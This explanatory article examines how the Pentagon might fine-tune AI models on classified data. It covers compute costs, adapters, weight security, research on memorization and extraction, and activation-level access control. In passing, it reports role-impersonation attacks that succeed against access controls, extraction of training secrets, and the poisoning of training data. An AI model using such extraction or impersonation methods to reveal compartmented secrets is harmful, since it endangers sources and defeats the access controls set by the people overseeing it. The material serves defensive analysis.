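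Rare objects cause a further problem. Suppose a trained model is right on 87 percent of 2,000 commercial images. The usual 95 percent margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of images. Here the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. But a new missile launcher might appear in only 30 classified images. If the model is right on 26 of them, again 87 percent, the margin grows to about 12 points. Commercial images can make a model look thoroughly tested when the evidence on the objects that matter most is still thin. (These figures are invented.)

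Even a very good result from the unclassified stage wouldn't show that the Pentagon needs to train on secrets, because that stage measures only the value of specialized training. If commercial images supply most of the improvement, there is less reason to risk training on classified ones. The Pentagon could easily check this by installing the model trained on commercial images on a classified network and having it identify objects in classified images without changing its weights. The remaining errors would show how much room was left for classified training to help. O'Donnell's sources didn't mention such a test.

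The first stage also does not test security on its own, because it is harmless for a model to repeat a detail from a commercial photograph. Engineers could plant invented secrets in the unclassified training set and then try to extract them from the model. This would give some warning of what the model might retain from real reports, but it would not test whether officials could keep compartments separate or control which company employees see the data.

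### What nobody disclosed

O'Donnell mentioned OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI because both had agreed to let their models run in classified settings. Neither he nor his sources said which companies would do the training. Engadget inferred that OpenAI and xAI were likely candidates and that Anthropic was a doubtful one, given its dispute with the government over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The sites and classification levels are also unknown. A project limited to Secret data could use an IL6 system, but compartmented intelligence would need stricter arrangements and a much smaller group of users. Nobody has identified the data sets, though O'Donnell warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in a model. The training method is not public either. Engineers might adjust all of a model's weights, or leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set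 of extra weights that they can store separately.

The official gave no budget or start date. The Intercept (2026) published details in September from more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million for AI prototypes, but the companies signed them in July 2025, eight months before O'Donnell's report, so the figure is not a price for classified training. A Pentagon official told German in April 2026 that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but declined to discuss the timeline or the software architecture.

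## How training inside an accredited data center would work

Neither the Pentagon nor any AI company has published a technical design for training on classified data, so the steps below are reconstructed from ordinary practice in classified computing and commercial fine-tuning. The real arrangements may differ. The worked figures assume an invented model size of 100 billion weights, because the leading companies keep their models' sizes private.

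### Bringing in the model

Before any weights arrived, an official would have to accredit the machines for training. The official would need to examine things a question-answering system lacks, such as a large store of files from many offices and software that changes the model. Guidance specifically for AI data centers is only starting to appear. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers the centers' threats and security gaps. The draft carries out a Trump administration plan for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

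The company would then supply a copy of the weights of its commercial model. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Somebody would carry the drive in or send the file over an approved link from a less sensitive network. Technicians would compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the company's figure to confirm that nobody had altered the copy on the way.

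OpenAI has already delivered a model to Los Alamos, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) that the weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. By August 2025 the lab's Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Keating also writes that data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is now training data for AI, but he doesn't describe anyone using it to change o3's weights.

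### Choosing and labeling the data

Officials would next decide which files to use. If the naval analyst's office offered its fifty thousand reports, including the one from the welder, staff would check that each was marked correctly, because nobody can correct the markings after training. They would also remove duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated in its training data.

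"Labeling" can also mean supplying the correct answers. Raw reports are enough if the model only has to predict the next word. To teach it an analyst's judgment, staff would need examples that pair a problem with a good answer. The problem might be the welder's report and three earlier reports on the same submarine, and the answer might be the assessment an experienced analyst wrote at the time. For images, the answers would be outlines and names like those Enabled Intelligence's staff produce.

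The engineers would set aside perhaps one example in twenty for testing. They would also keep a list of every file in the training set. If an agency later withdraws a report, a security officer could use the list to identify which models were trained on it, although this wouldn't remove the report from their weights.

Someone should also check the training data for text that an adversary has planted to distort the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most advanced models, calls for automated screening and human review of all data from outside, but it describes reliable detection as an unsolved research problem. Intercepted messages and captured documents would be hard cases, because an analyst may want the model to learn from them even though an adversary wrote them.

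Checking the markings on a billion tokens of reports by hand would take one person about ten years of full-time work. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, or 1.25 million reports of 600 words, and at one minute per report the checking would take almost 21,000 hours. Software could do much of it, but then the agency would be relying on the software to notice a missing compartment label.

### The training run

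Engineers estimate the computing work with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. When the model predicts a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backward to find how the loss depends on each weight takes about four more.

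Training a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A good graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does this work, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40 percent of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's Hopper generation. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from one another. At that rate, one GPU would take 1.5 million seconds, or about 417 hours, and 64 GPUs would take 6.5 hours.

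That is a small job for a large computer. Venado, which is already on a classified network, has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, so 64 would be a fortieth of the machine. Venado belongs to the Energy Department and serves the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is useful here only as a size comparison. The naval office's fifty thousand reports come to about 40 million tokens, which the 64 GPUs would process in 16 minutes.

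Memory decides how many GPUs the engineers need at a minimum. During full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, the computer has to hold much more than the model itself. A common method uses 16 bytes for each weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for the rate at which the loss changes with it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that help to set the size of each step

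A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes of memory. A GPU with 80 gigabytes holds a twentieth of that, so the run needs at least 20 GPUs, plus memory for the intermediate results of the calculation. Sixty-four GPUs have 5.1 terabytes in total, which is comfortably enough.

With ten times the data, the same 64 GPUs would need 65 hours, or a little under three days, but no more memory, because the model would be the same size. Checking the markings at a minute per report would take a hundred years of work instead of ten, so it would delay the project far more than the computing would. A model ten times larger would need ten times the memory and ten times the computing. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and software rewards the good ones, also takes more computing than the formula predicts, because the model has to generate all those answers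 first.

During the run, engineers watch the loss on the examples they set aside. Suppose it falls from 2.1 after one pass through the data to 1.9 after two, then rises to 2.0 after three, while the loss on the training examples keeps falling. The model has begun to learn particular reports at the expense of general patterns, and the engineers should go back to the version from the second pass. They can do this because they save copies of the model during training. Each copy takes 1.2 terabytes, including the precise weights and running averages. Any copy may contain the welder's report, so the data center has to guard and account for all of them, including the ones engineers discard.

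### Full fine-tuning or an adapter

Engineers can also leave the company's weights fixed and train only an adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. The usual kind of adapter adds a correction to a matrix W, and builds the correction by multiplying two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67,108,864 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they have 262,144 weights, or 0.39 percent of the number in W. Their product still has a correction for every weight in W, but the low rank keeps the corrections from varying independently, which limits how complicated the overall change can be.

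The table assumes that an adapter changes every matrix in the model in the same proportion.

| For 100 billion weights and a billion tokens | Full fine-tuning | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that training adjusts | 100 billion | About 390 million |
| Memory, before intermediate results | 1.6 terabytes | About 0.2 terabytes |
| Computing time | 417 GPU-hours | About 280 GPU-hours |
| Size of the file that results | 200 gigabytes | About 0.8 gigabytes |

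The adapter saves much more memory than time, because the software still has to pass every token through the whole model and trace the loss back through it. It only skips calculating a change for each of the fixed weights.

For classified work, keeping the adapter in a separate file may matter more than the savings. Engineers could train one adapter on the submarine reports and another on the air-defense reports, then load only the one each user is allowed to use. The naval analyst would get the company's model with the submarine adapter, while the radar analyst would get the same model without it. This would restore some of the access control that training takes away, but only at the level of whole adapters. Anyone allowed to use the submarine adapter would get whatever it learned from all fifty thousand reports.

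An analyst who needs two subjects is harder to serve, because separately trained adapters can interfere with each other when added together. The safest course is to train another adapter on both sets of reports. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of n compartments, or 1,023 for ten. Most would have no users, but an agency might still have to train and test dozens of adapters.

Adapters also tend to learn less than full fine-tuning does from a large body of unfamiliar material. They are often good enough to teach a model a format or a narrow skill, such as grading sources in the agency's style. An agency that wanted the model to learn the contents of a decade of reporting on a foreign navy would have more reason to adjust all the weights.

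### Testing the result and admitting users

Engineers would test the finished model before anyone used it for real work. They would run the examples they had set aside through both the new model and the company's original, giving the original a good retrieval system to make the comparison fair. They would also check whether training had damaged other skills, such as writing code, or changed what the model refuses to do, since training can weaken the safeguards that the company built into the commercial version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before it replaces the old one, so they have some of the procedures in place.

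In the last set of tests, evaluators would try to make the model reproduce reports from its training set, and the results would affect who could use it. An official would then sign an authorization to operate for a particular mission, and administrators would open the model to named users. The cautious rule would be to admit only people with access to everything in the training set. If the set included reports from three compartments, a user would need access to all three, which could reduce a planned audience of thousands to a few dozen.

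### Why so little comes back out

When a file moves from an unclassified network to a classified one, everyone who can then read it is cleared for more sensitive material, so the main danger is malicious software or planted text. A file moving the other way might reveal a secret to people who shouldn't have it, and nobody can undo that.

Moving files in has been getting easier. Staff often moved data between unclassified and classified systems by burning CDs by hand (DISA, 2025). The 200-gigabyte model would fill about 290 CDs. DISA has announced a faster method for its software developers, which uses a cross-domain solution, a controlled link between networks of different sensitivity. Smith (2025) reported that the link connects IL5 and IL6 systems.

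Files leaving a classified system need a closer check. DCSA oversees contractors' classified systems, and its *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) requires staff to treat all media from such a system as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data on it, unless a trained person carries out a special high-to-low procedure. The file formats on the form are plain text, web pages and three kinds of image, all of which a person can open and inspect. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another nuclear weapons laboratory, a human reviewer passes or fails each file bound for the open network. Files that pass go into a collection area for transfer by tape. The software deletes files that fail and overwrites the space.

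A reviewer couldn't approve a set of trained weights in this way, because the file is a list of 100 billion numbers, and reading them would not reveal whether the model can produce the figure of twelve knots. The trained weights would almost certainly have to stay inside the data center, and so would the drive that brought in the company's original copy, once someone had connected it to the classified system. The data center probably also couldn't return a failed server to the manufacturer with its storage still installed, so it would need spare parts and cleared technicians on site.

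Engineers could still take some lessons out of the data center as text. They might write down the step size, the number of passes through the data and the overall test scores on a page that a reviewer could read in a few minutes. The reviewer would still have to be careful, because a line giving the model's accuracy on one class of foreign submarine would reveal that the United States has enough reports on that submarine to test a model.

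### Starting again with each new model

The trained weights can't go back to the company, so its next commercial model will have learned nothing from the classified data, and engineers will have to repeat the training on that model. Using an adapter doesn't avoid this, because its numbers are corrections to one particular set of weights and are useless or harmful when applied to another. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the old adapter won't load.

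The second round of training should be easier than the first because the training files, their markings, the analysts' answers and the tests, which took the most human effort, all remain in the data center. The computing takes hours or days. Approval is likely to be the slowest step, judging from OpenAI's experience with a much simpler product on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot platform.

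On February 9, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that a custom ChatGPT was coming to the platform. In mid-June, Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported that the company expected an early July launch. ChatGPT went live there on August 31, about eight weeks later than expected and 203 days after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, wrote that the launch followed "months of security testing". The product had cleared IL5, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The platform's operators had been through the process before, since it was already running Google's Gemini.

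The 203 days are not a forecast for classified training, because they include whatever engineering and negotiation took place alongside the security tests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* that about 3 million people were to get access, and a launch of that scale may have called for extra caution. Replacing an approved model with a newer one from the same company might go faster. But ChatGPT took more than six times as long as the 30 days that Hegseth wants between a model's public release and its military use, even though nobody had to train it on secret reports or test whether it would repeat them.

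Retraining also affects competition between the companies. An unnamed official told Vincent that the Pentagon was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". An office that has trained one company's model on its files can give the same files to a competitor, but it would have to pay for another round of training and testing before it could switch. Longer approval times give the office more reason to keep its current model.

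### Protecting the company's weights

The data center also holds the AI company's secret model weights. Anyone who copies them gets the product of the company's spending and research, and can run the model without the company's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND based partly on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The table shows the top three.

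| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights during use, where available | 4 |
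| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence | 8 |

In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need the national security community's help to reach it. An accredited data center would provide some of that help because it already has an isolated network, guards and cleared staff.

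Later work is more optimistic about running models than about training them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, concludes that proven technology is now good enough to build SL5 facilities for models that are already trained. The design relies on data diodes (links that physically carry data in only one direction), fixed software, and very limited physical access. Those restrictions would be awkward for training, because engineers often have to correct their code and restart a run, and every software change would need a new security review.

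Thiergart and colleagues do cover training in their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that includes security staff from AI companies and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. In their design, training takes place in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of an already isolated network, where only tested and signed code may run. Each enclave must fit inside one building. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection makes stealing a large file slow even if every other defense fails, and legitimate large transfers go out on encrypted drives.

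The draft calls for chips that keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, so that even someone who controls the host computer can't read them. Current hardware doesn't fully provide this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection still depends partly on the host's main processor, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, describes existing protections as too weak for highly sensitive national security settings and proposes dedicated hardware to protect weights there.

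IL6 accreditation therefore doesn't show that a company's weights are secure at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have left a detailed comparison of the two for a later version. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about the security measures. Some thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

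The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Weights have leaked, however, and RAND cites models from Meta and Mistral. In both cases the leaked copy came from outside the company, which had shared it with researchers or an early customer. A copy in a Pentagon data center would also be outside the company's control, though much more heavily guarded. It may even be safer there than on the company's own servers, which handle requests from millions of customers over the internet. But every additional copy is another target, and RAND warns that one poorly protected copy undoes the protection of all the others.

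Training on site exposes more of a company's technology than installing a chatbot does, because the company has to bring its training software as well as its weights. That software contains methods a competitor or a foreign government would like to have. According to a later RAND report, this kind of knowledge is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A company could limit the exposure by supplying a simplified training program, but the resulting model would be somewhat worse.

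A limit on how fast data can leave protects the company much better than it protects the Pentagon. At one megabit a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to send out the 200 gigabytes of weights, which would give the guards a good chance to notice. Sending the adapter, which contains everything learned from the classified reports, would take under two hours, and sending the text of the welder's report would take a few hundredths of a second.

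## Could a trained model reveal secrets to the wrong users?

Guards and slow connections can stop someone from sending the welder's report out of the data center, but they can't stop a model trained on the report from revealing it to a colleague on the same network who has no right to read it.

In O'Donnell's article, Aalok Mehta called this the biggest risk. He imagined a model trained on human intelligence that included an operative's name. If several parts of the Pentagon shared the model, it could reveal the name to a part that wasn't supposed to have it, which would put the operative in danger. He thought this would be hard to prevent completely if more than one group used the same model.

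He was much less worried about the data reaching the internet or going back to the AI company, and Engadget drew the same distinction in its summary. The data center's isolation and its checks on outgoing files support his view, because they make an outside leak difficult but put no barrier between two analysts with accounts on the same model. An employee who learns the operative's name from the model can still pass it on to outsiders from memory.

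Brian Raymond told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. The Iraq analyst in his example could ask for the real names of all the agency's human sources in some part of Asia, and a model trained on all the agency's files might list them in one answer. Raymond's company prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial reason to warn against training. His argument still holds, because it depends only on everyone querying the same weights.

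Emily Harding called the problem "kind of a Catch-22," because the files that would make a model most useful are often the ones an agency most needs to protect. She guessed that only 100 or 200 people in the intelligence community care deeply about it, but that millions of business people will face a milder version.

Models reproduce some of their training data, and the amount depends on the data and on how engineers train the model. German's claim that the right prompting could bring out the contents of any confidential file used in training is stronger than the research supports.

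### Measuring what a model has memorized

The clearest evidence comes from extraction, in which researchers get a model to reproduce text from its training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Early experiments recovered hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive. Later studies found that more text could be extracted from larger models, and that text repeated in the training data was easier to extract. Safety training did not reliably prevent extraction, and researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuned models leak personal information at even higher rates, which matters because the Pentagon's plan would probably rely on fine-tuning.

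Because a model usually picks its words partly at random, Luo and colleagues use a definition of extraction that allows for repeated attempts. If q is the chance that one attempt produces the secret, the number of independent attempts needed to reach a probability p of at least one success is

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If each question has a one in a thousand chance of drawing out the secret, it takes 693 questions to reach an even chance of a leak and 2,995 to reach a 95 percent chance. One analyst is unlikely to ask the same thing 693 times, but a hundred people in an office could each ask seven questions about the submarine in a week. Real questions vary in wording, so some are more likely than others to draw out the secret, but a low rate per question can still produce a leak when many people use a model.

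The type of model also affects how much it leaks. Most language models write one token at a time, while diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds. In a matched test, Luo and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information. But they also found that more rounds made exact reproduction more likely, and one eight-billion-weight diffusion model still reproduced someone's email address.

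Extraction tests can miss a secret that a model has partly learned. Exposure, a measure that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, can detect it:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose the operative could have any of a million names. Engineers put each name into the same sentence, have the model calculate its probability, and sort the names from most to least likely. If the true name comes first, its exposure is 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits. If it ranks 500,000th, in the middle of the list, its exposure is 19.9 − 18.9 = 1 bit. At rank 1,000, its exposure is about 10 bits. Even if the model never prints the name, a foreign intelligence service with access to these rankings could then cut its list of suspects from a million to a thousand.

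A secret's maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. If the speed at which the sonar fails could be any of 32 whole numbers, that speed's exposure can't exceed 5 bits, so engineers should not compare its score with a name's. The test also requires someone who already knows the true answer, so an agency would need testers with access to every compartment in the training set. It could measure exposure only for the secrets they thought to check.

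### The TRAP experiments

In a study published in September 2026, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, the chipmaker Nvidia and Purdue University, examined when fine-tuned models memorize sensitive details and how to prevent it without first marking those details. Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They also tested their defense on Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. They used three main kinds of training data.

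| Training data | Sensitive details | How the researchers tested memory |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Names, phone numbers and other personal details, which curators had replaced with realistic substitutes | They measured the probability of each detail at its place in the essay |
| Invented files on job applicants | Email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses | They took the file away and gave the model only the applicant's name and application number |
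| Published medical cases | A diagnosis linked to an invented patient number | They took the case away and gave the model only the patient number |

The researchers scored every detail in four ways, one of which was exposure. They then asked how well each score distinguished details in the training set from similar details that the model had never seen, using

memorization score = 2 × |A − 0.5|

where A is the chance that a randomly chosen training detail scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. If A is 0.5, the model treats both kinds alike and the memorization score is 0. If A is 0.95, the score is 0.9. A high score means that the training left a detectable trace, which is a lower bar than the model printing the detail.

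Memorization increased when the researchers kept training past the lowest held-out loss, the normal stopping point. It leveled off after roughly ten times as many passes through the data. In 35 experiments on the applicant files, average exposure rose from 2.4 bits at the normal stopping point to 3.6 after longer training. There were at most 64 candidates, so the maximum was 6 bits, and random ranking would average about 1.4. The model ranked the true secret first in 8 percent of cases at the normal stopping point and in 27 percent after longer training.

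Small training sets also increased memorization, because each example had a larger influence on the weights. After long training on 20 applicants, the model assigned their secrets about 5,500 times the probability it assigned to comparable secrets that were not in the training data. With 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7. Larger training steps (a larger η in the formula for updating weights) also increased memorization, even among models that fit their training data equally well.

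Memorization also depended on whether the model could work out a detail from the rest of the file. In one experiment, a hidden rule generated each applicant's portal number from facts in the file. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorized almost none of the numbers, but when the rule was too hard to learn, the model began to associate each number with a name. After long training with one of the hard rules, the two larger models reproduced the portal numbers of 15 to 20 percent of the training applicants without seeing their files.

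In the experiment closest to intelligence work, researchers hid 20 secrets among 2,000 examples. Each secret was an applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the file. When the researchers trained a model on those 20 examples alone, loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass, so they ended training there. In the larger set, the ordinary examples kept the loss falling for about ten passes, and the model saw the 20 secrets on every pass. The 70-million-weight model's preference for the true numbers was 66 times stronger than after training on the 20 alone, and the 160-million-weight model's was 15 times stronger.

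Larger models did not consistently memorize more when the researchers stopped at the lowest held-out loss. They did when training went on too long.

### What this means for a small classified data set

A file of intelligence reports resembles the 2,000 examples with 20 secrets. Most of a report is ordinary prose in a standard format, which a model can learn from thousands of other reports. The source's name or the figure of twelve knots is unpredictable, so the model can reduce its loss on that detail only by memorizing it. If 500 of the naval office's 50,000 reports contained such a detail, they would make up 1 percent of the file, the same share as the favorite numbers. The loss curve could look healthy throughout the run and give engineers no sign that the model was memorizing those details.

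The study's advice is to stop training early, take small steps and pool as much data as possible. The first two are easy to follow, but pooling conflicts with need to know. If engineers train only on the welder's small compartment, fewer people can query the model, but it will probably memorize more of each report.

These findings can't be used to estimate a leakage rate for a Pentagon model. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. In a related experiment that hid medical cases among other files, the extra memorization of rare secrets disappeared in the models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, because they learned the common material in one or two passes. A large commercial model might similarly learn the format of intelligence reports before it had seen the welder's report many times. An agency would have to test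 its own model, preferably by planting invented secrets in the training data at several frequencies.

### Preventing memorization during training

The researchers' defense, also called TRAP, splits the training data at random into two halves. Engineers first train a reference model on one half in the ordinary way. They then train the model they intend to use on the other half and compare the two models' probabilities for every token:

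advantage = ln(p_model) − ln(p_reference)

If the welder's report is only in the second half, the reference model has never seen it and might give "twelve" a probability of 0.02. As training raises the main model's probability to 0.6, its advantage reaches ln(0.6 / 0.02) = 3.4. Both halves contain the format of intelligence reports, so both models learn the format and neither gains much of an advantage on it. TRAP adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the advantage exceeds a threshold c:

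L = −ln(p_model) + w × max(0, advantage − c)

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Below the threshold, training proceeds as usual. Above it, w = 1 cancels the push toward "twelve", and w = 2 reverses it. Nobody has to mark the figure as secret beforehand.

TRAP cut the smallest model's worst of four memorization scores on the essays from 0.71 to 0.12, which is within the range chance could produce. It also worked well on the 20 favorite numbers hidden in the applicant files. An undefended model with 160 million weights memorized them almost perfectly. TRAP reduced the score to 0.08, about the level of an untrained model, while the held-out loss rose only from 0.012 to 0.015.

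The medical cases were harder. The table gives results for a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 cases. With so few cases, scores of up to about 0.26 can arise by chance, so small differences near the bottom mean little. The third column shows the typical probability, calculated from the loss, that the model gave each correct token in a new patient's diagnosis.

| Method | Loss on new cases | Typical probability of a correct token | Worst memorization score |
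|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, an ordinary technique against overfitting | 2.28 | 10% | 0.90 |
| TRAP, w = 2 | 2.64 | 7% | 0.38 |
| TRAP, w = 4 | 2.92 | 5% | 0.24 |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 3.11 | 4% | 0.24 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 16 | 3.93 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 4.57 | 1% | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning without any defense also had a loss of 2.28. TRAP therefore offered a better tradeoff than the alternatives, but reducing memorization to chance still halved the probability of a correct token. On Llama 3.1, TRAP roughly halved the memorization score and raised the loss by only about 0.1.

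TRAP has limits that matter for intelligence files. The final model learns from only half the data. The researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defense, and they offer no formal guarantee. The method also works best when each secret appears in only one half. If the welder's figure appears in the original report and three later assessments, a random split will put copies in both halves seven times out of eight. The reference model then learns the figure too, the main model gains little advantage, and the penalty may never apply. Engineers could reduce this problem by keeping all reports on the same source in the same half, but someone would first have to find those reports.

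Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. Its usual form for training limits how much each example can change the weights in one step and then adds random noise. It promises that, for any possible outcome,

P(outcome with the report) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure and ε is the privacy budget. A smaller budget gives more protection. Imagine that a model trained without the welder's report would produce the correct figure by luck once in 10,000 answers. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 would limit a model trained with the report to 2.7 in 10,000. With ε = 8 the limit would be about 30 percent, which would hardly reassure the welder.

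The usual differential privacy guarantee covers one training example. If five reports contain the same secret, the exponent becomes 5ε. At ε = 1, this raises the limit from 2.7 in 10,000 to about 150 in 10,000. Engineers can treat all reports on one source as a single example, but they must then add more noise to get the same protection.

In the medical experiment, differential privacy kept the memorization score low even at ε = 16, where e^ε is almost nine million and the formal guarantee is practically worthless. The researchers observed this protection in their tests, but no theorem guaranteed it. An agency that wanted provable protection would need a smaller ε, which normally reduces accuracy further.

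TRAP and differential privacy also have a drawback for authorized users. Both limit how well a model learns facts that appear in only one or a few reports, regardless of who will ask about them. Even the naval analyst, who is allowed to read the welder's report, couldn't rely on the model for the figure. This is acceptable if the agency is training the model to recognize a decoy launcher or grade a source, but not if it wants the model to retain the facts in the reports.

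### Keeping the secret out of a user's model

The agency could instead train a separate model for each group of users with the same access. The radar analyst's model would not have been trained on the welder's report, so no question could extract the figure from its weights. With ten compartments, the agency could need up to 1,023 models, one for each possible combination of access.

Suppose each compartment holds 100 million tokens, and the commercial model has 100 billion weights, as in the earlier calculation. Training once on all ten compartments would take about 417 GPU-hours. Each compartment belongs to 512 of the 1,023 combinations, so fully fine-tuning a model for every combination would take about 213,000 GPU-hours, or 139 days on 64 GPUs. The agency could skip the combinations that nobody holds, but if a report had to be withdrawn from one compartment, engineers might still have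 to retrain every model that included that compartment, up to 512 models.

With one adapter per compartment, ten compartments need only ten adapters, and withdrawing a report would mean retraining one of them. Software would load only the adapters that each user's permissions allow.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) both object that separate adapters become hard to maintain as roles and permission levels multiply. That is a serious problem for a company with hundreds of overlapping roles, but less so for an agency with ten stable compartments. Analysts who need several compartments at once are still the harder case. To find out whether the sonar flaw has changed the submarine's patrols, an analyst may need human-source reports and intercepted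 messages together. If those are in two compartments, neither adapter will have learned the connection between them.

An adapter doesn't stop memorization within its own compartment. In the experiment with 20 hidden numbers, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that an ordinary adapter of rank 64 still had a memorization score of 0.51 in a model with 160 million weights. Adding the TRAP penalty reduced the score to 0.14, and the held-out loss stayed lower than with undefended full fine-tuning. The agency could therefore use the adapter to keep outsiders away and the penalty to limit what each insider can get from it.

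Retrieval avoids the problem by leaving the secret in a file. The agency could train a model only on material that all its users are cleared to see, such as report formats, military abbreviations and some satellite images, and let the naval analyst find the welder's report by searching. But the model would not learn patterns spread across thousands of compartmented reports, and learning them was part of the case for training.

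### Controlling a model that already knows

If the agency wants one model trained on everything, it has to control what the model tells each user. Two teams, Zhang et al. and Sun et al., tried to do this inside the model. They share several members and are based mainly at the University of Science and Technology of China. Both teams work on activations, the numbers a model calculates between reading a question and choosing the next token. When the researchers gave a model the same question under different permissions, the activations in its middle layers formed separate clusters.

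Zhang and colleagues' method, AAAC, calculates the average activation for each permission class from a small set of labeled examples. When a user asks something, software measures how far the current activations are from the average for that user's permissions. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, the software refuses. In between, it changes the activations h before the calculation continues:

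new h = h + α(c_user − h) − β Σ(c_other − h)

Here c_user is the average for the user's own permissions, and the sum covers the averages for the permissions the user lacks. With the chosen settings, α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, the software pulls the activations toward permitted answers much more strongly than it pushes them away from forbidden ones.

The researchers tested AAAC on three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, using 11,000 invented questions about five company departments. The attacker in their tests was a logged-in user with low privileges who pretended to have a different role. This fits Mehta's concern about insiders quite well.

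| Model | Restricted terms in ordinary use, without control → with AAAC | Successful attacks: no control | Written access rules | AAAC | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% → 0.7% | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% → 0.9% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.6% → 0.5% | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% | 10.3% |

AAAC clearly beat written rules, but about one attack in eleven still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 61 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The tests covered only single questions. A user could spread a request over a conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that AAAC doesn't track information that builds up this way.

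PERMIT, from Sun and colleagues, trains its corrections instead of calculating averages. It identifies the few directions in which permissions change the activations most. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation. PERMIT adjusts the activations only along such directions, so it can leave most of the model's behavior unchanged. The version that worked best shifts the activations and increased the number of weights by less than 0.002 percent.

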